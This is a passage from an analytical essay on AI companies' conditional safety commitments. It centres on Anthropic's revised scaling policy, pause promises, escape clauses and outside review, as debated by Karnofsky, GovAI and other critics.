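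Promises based on scenarios are especially open to this kind of abuse because a company that writes its own scenarios can make its duties apply only in futures it considers unlikely. The invented developer could promise to pause if every AI company were careful, and confidently expect never to pause. There is no evidence that Anthropic chose its scenarios for this reason, but it could make the suspicion easier to dismiss by publishing the scenarios it rejected.

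### Two numbers behind the disagreement

A simple calculation can separate Karnofsky's concern from his critics'. Suppose the invented developer reaches a point where its promise requires a pause. Let *p* be the chance that pausing is right, which depends on how well the people who wrote the promise foresaw the future. Let *a* be the chance that the developer would pause without a promise if pausing were right. For simplicity, assume that without a promise it would never pause when it shouldn't.

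In the original regret table, the regret was 5 for carrying on when the developer should have paused, and 2 for pausing when it should have carried on. The expected regret is 2(1 − *p*) for a developer that always keeps its promise, and 5*p*(1 − *a*) for one that never made the promise.

| Chance that the developer would pause without a promise when it should (*a*) | When the promise is better |
|---|---|
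| 0% | If *p* is above 29% |
| 50% | If *p* is above 44% |
| 90% | If *p* is above 80% |
| 100% | Never |

Karnofsky mainly argues that *p* is lower than people think, while his critics argue that *a* is low. An employee and an outsider could agree that *p* is 60% and still want different policies. If the employee puts *a* at 90% and the outsider puts it at 50%, she should prefer to leave the company free and he should want the promise.

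The table assumes that the developer keeps its promise to pause. If its board can revise the promise at any time, the developer may drop the promise in the cases where it wouldn't have paused without it, and the promise will then achieve much less.

### Escape clauses

The early proposals tried to make strict promises safer by stating when a company could stop keeping them. These exceptions soon became broader:

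| Where the clause appeared | When the company could relax its limits |
|---|---|
| **METR's proposal, September 2023** | It believes that the risk from other developers' progress is unacceptably high, and has exhausted other ways to prevent it, including intensive advocacy for regulation. |
| **Anthropic's first policy, September 2023** | There is an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor is about to cause a global catastrophe and AI would help in the defense. |
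| **Karnofsky's example, 2024** | A developer that isn't keeping the same commitments is close to building more capable models. |
| **Anthropic's second policy, October 2024** | Another developer has crossed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards. |

Under METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a company that used the clause would have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that its own work was no longer safe. This would be embarrassing, so a company would probably not use the clause lightly. It would also have to work with governments on immediate limits for every developer, including itself. Karnofsky's example, in his primer for the Carnegie Endowment, is a single sentence that includes neither requirement, though he refers readers to METR's more detailed wording.

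Karnofsky now thinks METR's version overestimated both how clearly tests would reveal danger and how much policymakers would care. If a company used its escape clause today, he expects nobody would be alarmed and other developers would conclude they could drop their commitments whenever they became inconvenient. He may be right, but Anthropic removed its promise without using the clause, so his prediction wasn't tested.

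GovAI considered three options for Anthropic. Anthropic could keep its promise and pause when necessary, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause, which would give it a reason to argue that its models added little to the world's total risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and add other measures. GovAI preferred the third option, although its first reaction to the rewrite had been rather negative. The loss of the promise troubled GovAI less than it troubled others, partly because GovAI had already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

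The third option doesn't fully remove the bad incentive in the second. Anthropic can still justify going ahead by arguing that its models add little to the total risk, although this can require a higher level of approval.

GovAI also suggests less demanding ways for Anthropic to bind itself. The company could promise a minimum number of staff or a minimum budget for its Roadmap goals, or require board approval before releasing any model above a set capability level. A staffing promise would restrain the company much less than a promise to pause, but outsiders could easily check it and it wouldn't depend on competitors. It is also hard to imagine a scenario where the company would badly regret it.

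### Proving that the condition holds

As GovAI explains, Anthropic's old policy started from a high level of protection, which the company could lower if competitors had weaker safeguards. The rewritten policy starts from a lower level, and Anthropic promises to go further only if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. As a result, when Anthropic lacks information about competitors, the weaker rules now apply instead of the strict ones.

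Karnofsky defends this because companies know little about each other's safeguards and unreleased models. He opposes a promise to pause unless there is positive evidence about what competitors are doing, because it could force Anthropic into a very costly pause that nobody thinks is a good idea. The same objection applies to the reversed promise that the invented developer considered earlier, which was to pause unless it has clear evidence that a close rival is careless. Karnofsky expects the competitor clauses in Anthropic's current policy to do little harm or good.

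Competitors could supply some of the missing evidence. Karnofsky writes that if Anthropic had strong assurance against catastrophic harm from misaligned models, it would probably be quite public about it, and would offer to show any secret evidence to relevant parties in private. A careful company has a reason to do this if its rivals have promised to match it, because the proof would oblige them to spend as much on safety as it does. A rival's silence would then be weak evidence of poor safeguards, since the rival might only be protecting trade secrets.

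Contingent promises can also leave everyone waiting. Suppose Birch and Cedar, the rivals in the earlier story, each promise to match the other's safeguards. Both can keep their promises by doing nothing. At least one company has to act first without assurance that the other will follow, so purely contingent promises still need an unconditional one to start them off.

### Would a lone pause make the world safer?

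Karnofsky thinks that in the political climate of early 2026, a lone pause would have made Anthropic look deluded and spurred on its competitors, probably helping them to raise money and recruit staff. He also argues that a company's call for everyone to stop is more persuasive if that company is winning, much as the leader in a game is the most credible player to offer a draw. GovAI is more hopeful, and thinks a pause would have shown that Anthropic took the risks seriously and might have prompted others to act.

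Karnofsky thinks a developer could be right to pause alone in some circumstances, and he has a private document about what those circumstances might be. He doubts he could describe them precisely enough for a promise. Habryka, who disagrees with him about much else, asked him to publish the document. Even a non-binding list would let outsiders ask Anthropic whether each circumstance had arisen.

The delay that Anthropic announced in November 2026 provides a little evidence. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares jumped on the news, so investors don't always punish a developer for slowing down. But share prices don't measure safety, and six weeks is a short delay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (CyberScoop, 2026) reported that Amodei said he could extend it if he wasn't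 satisfied with progress on safety and security by January. A long extension would be a better test, because it would cost Anthropic more and give its competitors time to respond. Mowshowitz has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong about Anthropic if it ever pauses for an extended period at significant cost, but a six-week delay with a rising share price hardly meets that standard.

Outside reviewers could make such pauses more informative. Before a pause, they could record what the company planned to do with the time and how they expected its competitors to react. Afterwards, they could compare both with what happened. Otherwise, it will be hard to tell whether a pause made a model safer or only delayed it.

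### Does political will depend on what companies say?

Karnofsky's argument assumes that governments won't soon force every developer to slow down. He says political support for slowing AI has fallen well short of what he hoped for in 2023, when the prospects for strict regulation were roughly at their peak. Some critics reply that Anthropic has helped create the political climate it now cites as a constraint. One wanted Amodei to say clearly that a pause was possible and desirable, instead of treating political will as outside the company's influence. GovAI makes the milder point that if Anthropic believes only regulation can stop a race, by its own logic it should push harder for regulation.

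Habryka goes further and declares if-then commitments dead. In his view, the AI safety community spent years on tests and conditional promises when it should have been telling lawmakers that progress was already too fast. Karnofsky replied that he had seen almost no political support for slowing AI immediately, and more support for rules based on tests and if-then commitments. Both relied mainly on their own experience of policy discussions, so neither account is conclusive.

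There is better evidence that lawmakers copy what companies do. According to GovAI, company safety policies served as a foundation for the EU's AI Act and for laws in California and New York. Karnofsky has noticed this tendency too, and sees it as a reason for companies to adopt practical safety measures that regulators can later make compulsory. Mowshowitz uses the same tendency to argue against him, since regulators will have less to copy if companies promise less. So far, regulators have mostly copied the duty to have a safety policy. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers are also supposed to go ahead only if the risks are acceptable, but each developer makes the initial judgment about its own models.

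By November 2026, Anthropic had moved closer to its critics. Amodei wrote in an essay that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. According to CyberScoop, he also urged federal pauses in AI training. If Congress acts, it will be hard to tell how much his essay contributed, especially after a year of widely reported AI accidents.

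An outside reviewer could at least check whether a company's lobbying matches its public statements. Anthropic's policy already requires it to describe what it has done to encourage regulation if it justifies going ahead by pointing to the risk from competitors. The reviewer could compare that description with the bills the company supported or opposed. Independent findings about risk might also persuade legislators who suspect that an AI company's warnings are advertising.

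### Who decides that a scenario has arrived?

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company should do next. The officer also decides how to interpret the policy. So unless the board or the Trust has to approve the decision, the same people judge whether the conditions for a pause have been met and would have to order it.

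Anthropic has added some checks. In April 2026, it gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. A review is required if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publicly disagree with its reasoning. At least 200 employees also see the full report, and staff can report possible violations anonymously.

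But the reviewers can't block a decision, and their comments may come too late to influence it. They receive the report up to a week after the board does, then have 30 days to respond. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board considers the report, but hasn't promised this. A separate yearly review covers only whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether its decisions were sound.

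Karnofsky explains that suitable reviewers are hard to find. Many Anthropic employees have friends in the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. An unreasonable reviewer could also do a lot of damage, because Anthropic can't easily defend itself publicly without revealing secrets. GovAI replies that Anthropic could do more to help create suitable organizations, for instance by committing to work with them.

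Even a simple event can be hard to judge from outside. CyberScoop reported that the six-week delay was to the model's release, while ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) described a delay to training. A competitor that had promised to match any pause in training would have needed to know which account was right.

Someone who reviews only Anthropic also can't assess its competitors' safeguards, which two of Anthropic's three scenarios depend on. A reviewer with access to several companies could do this without passing on their secrets, by telling each company only whether every developer with a highly capable model had strong safeguards. If one developer refused access, the reviewer would have to say it didn't know, so each company would still have to say in advance whether it would pause or carry on in that case.
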